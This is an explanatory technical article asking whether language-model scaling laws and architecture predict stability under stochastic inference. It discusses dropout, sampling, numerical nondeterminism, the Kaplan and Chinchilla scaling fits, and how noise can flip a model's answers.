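# Do scaling laws predict robustness as well as accuracy? Model size and architecture as predictors of stability under random inference

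## Accuracy, robustness and randomness at inference

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts a language model's loss (a measure of its average prediction error) from its parameter count, training data or training compute. It does not show whether a larger model will also be more stable, meaning that its answers stay the same when part of the computation is random. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) compared 19 small models and reported that architecture, the design of the network, predicted this stability better than parameter count did.

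Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how stable their answers are. In an invented example, models A and B each average 80 per cent on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets the same 800 questions right on every run. Model B always gets the same 700 right and the same 100 wrong, and answers the other 200 at random, with an even chance of being right. If each model takes the test twice, about 100 of B's answers will change and none of A's will. B's score varies little between runs, because the random answers give it a standard deviation of only about seven questions, or 0.7 of a percentage point. Someone who compared only the scores, even over many runs, would therefore think the two models were nearly identical.

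Both models have the same accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Stability is how little the output changes when only the random draw changes. It doesn't depend on whether the output is right, so a program that prints "yes" to every question is perfectly stable, as is Model A.

Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under a disturbance, and the term means little unless one names the disturbance. Typing errors in the questions, for instance, might lower A's accuracy by twenty points and B's by two. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures robustness to changes of prompt, as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across different wordings and orderings of the same benchmark. Researchers use the term loosely. Caiado and Hahsler's "dropout robustness" covers two properties, since it requires both high accuracy under random inference and a small spread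 of scores between runs.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent should be right. If model A gives 99 per cent to every answer, it is badly calibrated, even though it is stable and fairly accurate. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, that neural networks tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training data.

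### The parts of a language model

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are weights, which multiply the signals that pass from one layer to the next. "Size" and "scale" here refer only to the parameter count.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Developers first train a model on a large general body of text (pretraining) and often train it further on a narrower task (fine-tuning). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

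Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two sublayers each. The attention sublayer lets each position in the text take in information from other positions, and the feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately. In an encoder-only transformer such as BERT, each position can use the text before and after it, and the model is trained to fill in hidden words. In a decoder-only transformer such as GPT-2, each position can use only the text before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token, which lets it generate text.

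Architecture covers these choices and the network's depth and width. It does not cover the training recipe, which consists of the data, the objective, the dropout setting and any fine-tuning. BERT and GPT-2 differ in both architecture and recipe, so a difference in stability between them is not necessarily due to architecture. The cleanest test of size is to compare models within a family, where one developer releases the same design in several sizes, all trained with the same recipe.

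### Where chance enters

Stochastic inference means running a trained model in such a way that chance affects its output. The most familiar source of chance is token sampling. The network produces a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

It then draws a token at random in those proportions. $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different draw early on can change the rest of a long answer.

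Randomness can also occur inside the network. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero, and a variant, dropconnect, sets randomly chosen weights to zero. Analogue chips store weights as electrical quantities, which can pick up noise. Researchers imitate this noise by adding small random numbers to the weights of an ordinary model.

The last source of randomness is computer arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many requests the machine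 handles together). In the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared.

Nine points on 30 problems is fewer than three problems, so the variation is smaller than it sounds. A comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more informative, because that model is about the same size and from the same line but varied by only 1.71 points. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before it answers, and Yuan and colleagues allowed it up to 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also found that the DeepSeek model's two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied, so a rounding error can swap them. In this case at least, training and answer length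 matter a good deal even when parameter count is about the same.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the parallel threads of a graphics processor, whose scheduling can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation for ordinary language-model inference, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. It attributes the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of addition. Users cannot see these changes. When the company drew 1,000 answers at temperature 0 from a large Qwen model, it got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With calculation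 routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that those routines slow the serving program SGLang by about 34 per cent on average. SGLang also lets a user fix the random seed of a single request, which makes the answer exactly repeatable even at a temperature above 0. Most experiments don't use such a safeguard. Yuan and colleagues warn that the spread between sampled runs then reflects both the model's own uncertainty and rounding effects, and that researchers who ignore this will overstate the model's uncertainty.

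### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training method. Its purpose was to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a layer during training as

$$\mathbf{y} = f(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}) \circ \mathbf{m}, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

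where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to the layer, $\mathbf{W}$ its weights and $f$ a simple non-linear function. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is a list of ones and zeros, one per neuron, and each entry is zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. Every training step draws a new mask. After training, the usual practice is to switch dropout off and multiply the layer's output by $1-p$, to make up for the fact that all the neurons are now present. (Many programs do the equivalent rescaling during training instead.) The network then gives one fixed answer per input, apart from rounding.

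Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout active at inference. A network trained with standard dropout processes the same input $T$ times, each time with a new random mask (here $T$ is the number of passes, not the temperature). The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction, and their spread shows how much the prediction depends on which neurons were dropped. The method doesn't change the weights, so it works on any existing network trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

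*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave a reason to read the spread as uncertainty, not only as the result of a stress test. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over all sets of weights rather than settling on one. This distribution, the posterior, favours weights that fit the training data, and the model predicts by averaging over it. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so a standard approach is to choose a simpler distribution and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution produced by setting random columns of weight matrices to zero, which is what dropout does. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, brings this distribution as close as it can get to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a well-studied Bayesian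 model of unknown functions.

If that is right, each mask picks out one plausible set of weights. Where the data pin down the answer, the plausible networks agree. Where the data do not, they disagree and the outputs spread. For a network that predicts a single number, the variance of the prediction is

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^{2}$$

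where $\hat{y}_t$ is the output of pass $t$. The constant $\tau^{-1}$ stands for noise in the data, which no amount of agreement between networks would remove. The rest is the variance between passes, and this part is the epistemic uncertainty: uncertainty that comes from disagreement between random passes, or between the members of an ensemble of separately trained networks. The same distinction applies to classification. Two passes that give "yes" 90 per cent and 10 per cent average to 50 per cent, as do two passes that both give 50, but only the former pair disagrees.

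Gal and Ghahramani tested a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They gradually rotated a picture of the digit 1 to make twelve images, then ran the classifier on each image 100 times with dropout on. It labelled the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the middle images, the output probability of a 5 ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 over the 100 passes. A single run with dropout off would not have shown this variation, which is why they caution against treating a network's output probability as its confidence.

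A less famous result in the same paper bears more directly on architecture. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values beyond its end. The spread widened as the inputs moved away from the data when the function $f$ was ReLU, which can grow without limit, but stayed bounded when $f$ was tanh, which levels off. Dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, tried on the tanh network, gave almost the same spread once training had finished. The choice of $f$ therefore affected the spread on this toy problem of about 200 data points, but a low spread from the tanh network far outside the data would not show that its prediction was accurate.

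### Dropout in present-day language models

The Bayesian argument assumes that the network was trained with dropout, and most recent large language models probably were not. BERT, GPT-2 and the encoder-decoder model T5 used the usual dropout rate of 0.1. Meta reports none for LLaMA, its family of decoder-only models. Developers had less reason to use dropout by then, because a single pass through a huge body of text repeats few examples and gives the model little chance to overfit.

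In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether the developers were right to abandon dropout. They pretrained BERT-base and two decoder-only Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) for a single epoch at dropout rates from 0 to 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss and scored higher on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, and, after fine-tuning, on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Early dropout, which applies the masks only in the first part of training, also did worse than no dropout.

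At sufficient scale, the models without dropout were also easier to edit with MEND, a technique that changes a single stored fact by adjusting the weights. The researchers hypothesize that dropout forces a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit misses some of them. If so, a model trained without dropout should lack spare copies and suffer more when a mask removes neurons at inference. That last step is an inference, because the experiments measured editing and accuracy, not stability. The largest model was also small by current standards, though the result agrees with choices that developers of much larger models had already made.

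Developers still use dropout when text is scarce and they must train on it repeatedly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for overfitting in that setting, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) uses dropout on the hidden layers as a baseline for its method, which masks input tokens instead. Dropout is also still used in fine-tuning, where Liu, Bauer and Manning themselves left it on.

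Dropout at inference is mostly a research probe. It suits older and smaller models, especially those of the BERT and GPT-2 generation, which were trained with dropout. On a large model trained without dropout, it still measures sensitivity to missing neurons, but Gal and Ghahramani's reason for interpreting the result as uncertainty no longer applies. It also multiplies the computation by the number of passes, and ordinary users never see its effects.

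Token sampling affects every user, and some developers now discourage or prevent users from reducing its randomness. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse performance on difficult mathematics. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the two other common sampling controls. Users of such a model can learn how much an answer depends on sampling only by asking the same question again.

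## What scaling laws predict and how they treat architecture

A very large language model costs so much that its developer can usually train it only once. Scaling laws let the developer forecast the model's loss beforehand by training many small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending the curve to the planned size. Predicting accuracy requires a further step.

### Loss and parameter count

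Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained decoder-only transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text. When a model had plenty of data and trained almost until its loss stopped falling, its loss on unseen text closely followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

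where $N$ is the parameter count. The constant $N_c$ depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent $\alpha_N$ sets how fast the loss falls as models grow. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, so the larger model has about 16 per cent lower loss. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from 5.9 to 9.3 per cent.

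Kaplan and colleagues found similar power laws for training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. They had no solid theory to explain any of these laws, and they pointed out that the laws must fail somewhere, because text is not fully predictable and the loss therefore cannot fall to zero. The laws for compute and data also contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

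### Depth and width

The same paper reports that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss when the number of parameters is fixed. Outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers), a standard transformer has about $12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$ parameters, so one can trade depth for width and keep this number fixed. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the loss changed by only a few per cent. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

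Three per cent matters because the exponent is so small that, by the same law, a model needs about one and a half times as many parameters to lower its loss by that much. The rule also failed for networks with fewer than two layers and for extreme ratios of depth to width.

The finding that depth matters little also depends on leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. When Kaplan and colleagues included them, depth appeared to matter a good deal. The choice is important for small models, because ranking them by total parameter count partly ranks them by vocabulary size. BERT-tiny, one of the 19 models in Caiado and Hahsler's benchmark, has two layers of width 128, with about 0.4 million parameters outside the embeddings and about 4 million in total.

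Depth and width are also only a small part of architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found little effect of shape, but their two brief comparisons with other kinds of network showed that the kind of network did affect the loss. LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. Transformers that use the same weights in several layers did slightly better than standard ones with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than standard ones trained with the same amount of compute.

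### Training data and the floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

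where $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because a text can often continue in several ways. The second term is the cost of having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the cost of training for a limited time on limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. These exponents are not comparable with Kaplan's 0.076, since they describe only the part of the loss above the floor.

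They found the five constants by minimising the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss limits the influence of outlying runs. Because this kind of search can settle on a poor solution, they started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method as widely used.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a fixed total $C$, the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, because a slight shift between parameters and tokens no longer helps there. The best parameter count therefore grows as $C^{a}$, with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The fitted formula gave $a = 0.46$, and two methods that located the best size more directly from the training runs gave 0.50 and 0.49, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had found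 0.73, which favours much larger models trained on comparatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it can be.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test despite being a quarter of the size.

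The conclusion has lasted better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. They obtained

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla itself and the other two methods, while the new one implies about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the error. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The search for the best fit also stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why the original paper's interval for $a$, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have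 taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports another refit, which uses 115 points and estimates $a$ at about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original. Equal growth of parameters and tokens fits the evidence well. If a strong team with over 400 runs could misjudge an exponent this badly, exponents estimated from a handful of models deserve considerable doubt.

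The formula also shows why parameter count alone predicts even loss poorly. With the corrected constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.28, compared with 2.30 for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens, the recommended ratio. Developers have good reason to train small models on more tokens than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. So among models from different developers, a larger model may not have lower loss, let alone more stable answers.

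### From loss to accuracy

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. Chinchilla's results suggest that it usually does, but that the size of the gain is hard to predict. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is little more than 1 per cent lower. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent. Human forecasters had expected the best model a year later to score 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where accuracy fell from 37 to 32 per cent.

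Part of the difficulty is that accuracy can jump while loss changes smoothly. If a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 0.30, and a larger model gives it 0.45, the loss on that question falls by a third but the answer is still wrong. Raising the probability to 0.55 lowers the loss by another quarter and makes the answer right. In long answers, small differences in accuracy per token also add up. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time, independently, gets 20 in a row right 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, that rises to 82 per cent.

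Forecasting accuracy from loss therefore requires knowing how many questions lie close to the point where the answer flips. The average loss over a large body of text does not contain that information. This number also matters for stability, because these are the questions whose answers a little noise can change.

Some properties of a model's output barely change with its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 texts with Chinchilla and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The mean score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. They concluded that toxicity in text generated without a prompt is largely independent of how well a model predicts text. Scaling laws do not rule out that stability is also largely independent of loss.

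Architecture can also break the link between loss and accuracy. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, pretrained and fine-tuned over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. All the models had the same pretraining data, the same tokenizer and the same number of training steps, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to design. Four of the models reached almost the same pretraining loss:

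| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | GLUE score | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer, Large | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 |
| Switch Transformer, XL | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks. The Evolved Transformer has a layout that an automated search produced. The Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and the Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. The Funnel model matched the standard transformer's loss with four times the parameters, yet scored ten points lower on SuperGLUE. (Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly, so its row is weak evidence.)

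Even depth may matter more for accuracy than for loss. Tay and colleagues report that depth had an unusually strong effect on performance after fine-tuning in one of their earlier studies. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) cites the same study as evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning losses need not correlate. Accuracy forecasts are therefore safest within a single model family.

### Changed constants or changed exponents

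A different architecture can change the constant in a scaling law or its exponent. Suppose a new design has 5 per cent lower loss than a standard transformer at every size. Only the constant has changed, and the exponent is still 0.076. A standard transformer would need about twice as many parameters to match the new design, and a comparison of small models would correctly predict which design is better at large sizes.

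Suppose instead that the new design has 5 per cent lower loss at 100 million parameters but an exponent of 0.060. Its lead shrinks as the models grow and disappears at about 2.5 billion parameters, after which the standard transformer is ahead. A ranking of small models would be misleading about large ones. Both examples are invented, but how far any benchmark of small models can inform a choice among large ones depends on which example is closer to the truth.

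Tay and colleagues found signs that architecture changes the scaling exponent. The clearest case is the Performer, which replaces standard attention with a cheaper approximation. Between about 220 and 740 million parameters, the standard transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 and the Performer's from 2.23 to 2.16. If each pair of points lay on a simple power law, the exponents would be about 0.070 for the transformer and 0.027 for the Performer. Two points are too few to distinguish a smaller exponent from a higher loss floor, but in either case the gap widens with size.

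Of all the designs, the standard transformer improved most consistently with scale, although it was not always the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer had slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), where it also had fewer parameters. A version of ALBERT, which uses one set of weights for all its layers, got worse on tasks as it grew. Between 15 and 34 million parameters, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on the question-answering dataset SQuAD dropped from 77.1 to 27.3. Tay and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model shared weights between its encoder and decoder.

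These experiments are from 2022, and apart from the Switch models, the largest model had about 3 billion parameters. The main comparison has at most five sizes per design, and the trouble with the Chinchilla fit is a reason to be cautious about exact slopes estimated from so few sizes. The conclusion that the designs scale differently is much safer, because the differences are large and the training was the same.

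*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) looks for what the designs have in common, tracking error during training as a function of the network's norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights. The same laws appeared across architectures and datasets, but the exponents depended on details such as the training algorithm and the regularization (measures against overfitting). If this holds more widely, models can follow the same type of curve and still differ greatly, partly because of how they were trained.

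Parameter count and architecture are also harder to separate as predictors because the amount of computation per parameter varies between designs. The Switch Transformer uses only a small share of its many parameters at a time, whereas a Universal Transformer applies the same weights repeatedly and so does more computation with fewer parameters. Two such models can have the same number of parameters but use very different amounts of computation for each answer. Size is therefore a well-defined predictor within a model family, but across designs what it measures depends partly on architecture.

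### Robustness in the founding papers

In their introduction, Caiado and Hahsler write that scaling laws suggest larger models may be more robust, citing Kaplan and colleagues. Later they make a milder claim, that larger models should generalize better, citing both Kaplan and Hoffmann.

The claim that larger models are more accurate is fair as long as the amount of training text grows too. Chinchilla, trained on more text, outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size. The claim that larger models are more robust goes beyond the evidence, at least for robustness under random inference. Kaplan and colleagues used 10 per cent dropout in some of their training runs, but they report no results with dropout left on after training. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla's sampled texts with Gopher's, but did not measure how much Chinchilla's own answers varied when it received the same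 question again.

The closest support for the idea that scaling laws predict robustness comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models only on web pages and then measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other sources. The loss on these unfamiliar kinds of text fell steadily as the models grew, in parallel with the loss on web text. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, depth made no difference.

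This is good evidence that larger models predict unfamiliar text better, but not that they are more robust to the change of source. The gap between the two losses stayed roughly constant and, if anything, grew very slowly with size. Moving from web pages to books therefore raised the loss by about as much for a large model as for a small one, and the large model's lower loss on books reflects the lower loss it already had on web pages.

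Kaplan and colleagues also report that repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the final loss by roughly 0.02, and that this variation seemed to be about the same for models of different sizes. Each seed produces a different set of weights, so this variation does not measure how one trained model behaves under random inference.

Researchers have to fit scaling laws for uncertainty or for resistance to adversarial inputs separately from those for loss. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) believe *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* is the first study to fit scaling laws for any form of uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues published their laws for loss six years earlier.

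## Theoretical reasons why size might or might not reduce sensitivity to noise

The scaling laws for loss don't determine whether larger models are more stable, but averaging should make them so. Each neuron adds up signals from many others, so if dropout removes a few at random, the total should change less when the neuron receives more signals.

### Averaging over many signals

Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ signals of equal size $a$. Dropout removes each signal independently with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$, so the total is still $na$ on average. Each signal now has variance $a^2p/(1-p)$. The variances of independent signals add up, so the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its mean, is

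$$\text{relative noise} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

At the usual dropout rate of 0.1, this comes to 1.2 per cent for 768 signals (the width of BERT-base) and 1.0 per cent for 1,024 (the width of BERT-large). The dropout rate matters much more than this difference in width. At a rate of 0.6, the noise for 768 signals is 4.4 per cent.

At a fixed depth, a transformer's parameter count grows with the square of its width. If only averaging mattered, the noise would therefore fall in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the parameter count. Ten times as many parameters would mean 44 per cent less noise, compared with 16 per cent less loss under Kaplan's law.

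The calculation assumes that the signals are equal and have the same sign. If they are not, $n$ gives way to the effective number of signals:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If ten units produce the whole total, the effective number is 10 and the noise at a dropout rate of 0.1 is 10.5 per cent, however wide the network is. Cancellation also lowers the effective number. If 400 signals are $+1$ and 368 are $-1$, the total is 32, the effective number is 1.3 and the noise is 29 per cent. With random signs, the effective number averages 1 at any width, so widening the network does not reduce the noise.

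The signals may not be independent either, because those in later layers depend on the same masks in earlier ones. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the noise for 768 equal signals rises from 1.2 to 3.5 per cent, and increasing the width cannot reduce it below 3.3 per cent. But shared errors can cancel when the weights have opposite signs. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) derives a condition on the weights that determines whether shared or independent noise does more harm.

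Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured something close to the effective number of signals in the feed-forward sublayers of LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT models. They applied the same formula to the variance of the activations (the numbers that neurons output) along different directions, which gives a count of the directions that carry most of the variation. This count grew erratically and more slowly than the width. If the effective number of signals grew only as the square root of the width, 16 times as many parameters would cut the noise by 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it grew in proportion to the width.

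### Dominant activations in transformers

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few of these numbers are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, this was true of at most four of the about 40,000 numbers in the hidden states of a short text. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

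Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, and the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing four activations of about median size had no effect, and neither did fixing the massive ones at their average values. The massive activations therefore act as constants that the rest of the network depends on.

A random mask with a dropout rate of 0.1 would remove at least one of four such activations in 34 per cent of passes. It would remove all four in only one pass in 10,000, and Sun and colleagues did not test the loss of just one. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single number in the input to one feed-forward sublayer controls whether massive activations arise. In the models where that number has to be large, a mask that zeroed it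 alone could prevent all massive activations.

Large activations are not necessarily important. *DINOv3* (2025) also found a few dimensions with very large values in its 7-billion-parameter vision model, but removing them at inference made no significant difference to performance. The model's final normalisation layer had learned to scale them down.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found no trend towards larger models relying less on a few activations, which would make them less sensitive to noise. Twenty of the 24 recent models in their main analysis had massive activations by Sun's definition. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the largest activation rose with model size, from about 8,000 at 1.5 billion parameters to 22,000 at 32 billion. Differences between families were much larger, with a peak of 167 in Qwen3.5-27B and about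 700,000 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B. The peak varies mainly with the family, though it is only a rough guide to how much a model depends on a few units.

Architecture does not fully explain the differences between families either, because training can also change how concentrated a network's signals are. In checkpoints of Ling-mini, which share one design and size, the peak grew from about 7,600 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,200 after 20 trillion. *S2D* (2026) attributes extreme magnitudes mostly to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers after its developers replaced Adam.

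### From noise to changed answers

Noise inside a network matters to a user only if it changes the answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the score of its preferred answer is higher by a margin $\Delta$. If the noise in this margin is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the noise reverses the choice is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

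where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A margin of half the noise gives a 31 per cent chance of a flip, a margin equal to the noise gives 16 per cent, and a margin three times the noise gives 0.1 per cent.

This formula gives a second reason to expect larger models to be more stable, because lower loss usually comes with wider margins. With two possible answers, a loss of 0.5 on a question means a margin of 0.43 in favour of the right answer, and a loss of 0.3 means a margin of 1.05. If the noise is 0.5 in both cases, the chance of a flip falls from 19 to 2 per cent.

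When the model starts out wrong, however, lower loss can make its answer less stable. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.45 reduces the loss, but it also narrows the wrong answer's margin from 0.85 to 0.20. With the same noise, the chance of a flip rises from 5 to 34 per cent.

A wider margin also does not help if the noise grows with it. A model whose scores are all twice as large has twice the margin, but dropout moves the scores twice as far, so the flip rate stays the same. Token sampling is different because the temperature does not grow with the scores, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. A larger model could therefore become more stable under sampling without becoming more stable under dropout.

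Over a whole test, most changed answers come from questions whose margins are close to zero. If the margins there are spread evenly, with a share $g$ of all questions per unit of margin, the expected share of changed answers is about $0.4\,g\,\sigma$. With $g = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2 per cent of answers change. Halving the noise would halve that share, but the share also depends on $g$, which scaling laws for loss do not predict.

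For some questions, the gap between the top two scores stays near zero at any model size. If a sentence has two equally likely continuations, a perfect model would give them equal scores, and the slightest noise would determine which one it chose. The irreducible loss in Hoffmann's formula comes from this kind of text. Better prediction therefore creates stability only where there is a clear best answer.

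von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measured how margins change with width in image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks of 128 to 2,048 units per layer until nearly every training example was right, then measured how far an input had to move before the label changed. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this distance grew with width and then levelled off, as did the margin between scores relative to how steeply the scores can change. They had expected a plateau, because even the best possible classifier has a finite margin. Test accuracy was only about 50 per cent, though, so these networks were far from the best possible. The result supports the idea that larger networks have wider margins, at least up to a point, but the disturbance was a change to the image, with no randomness inside the network.

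### Noise across layers

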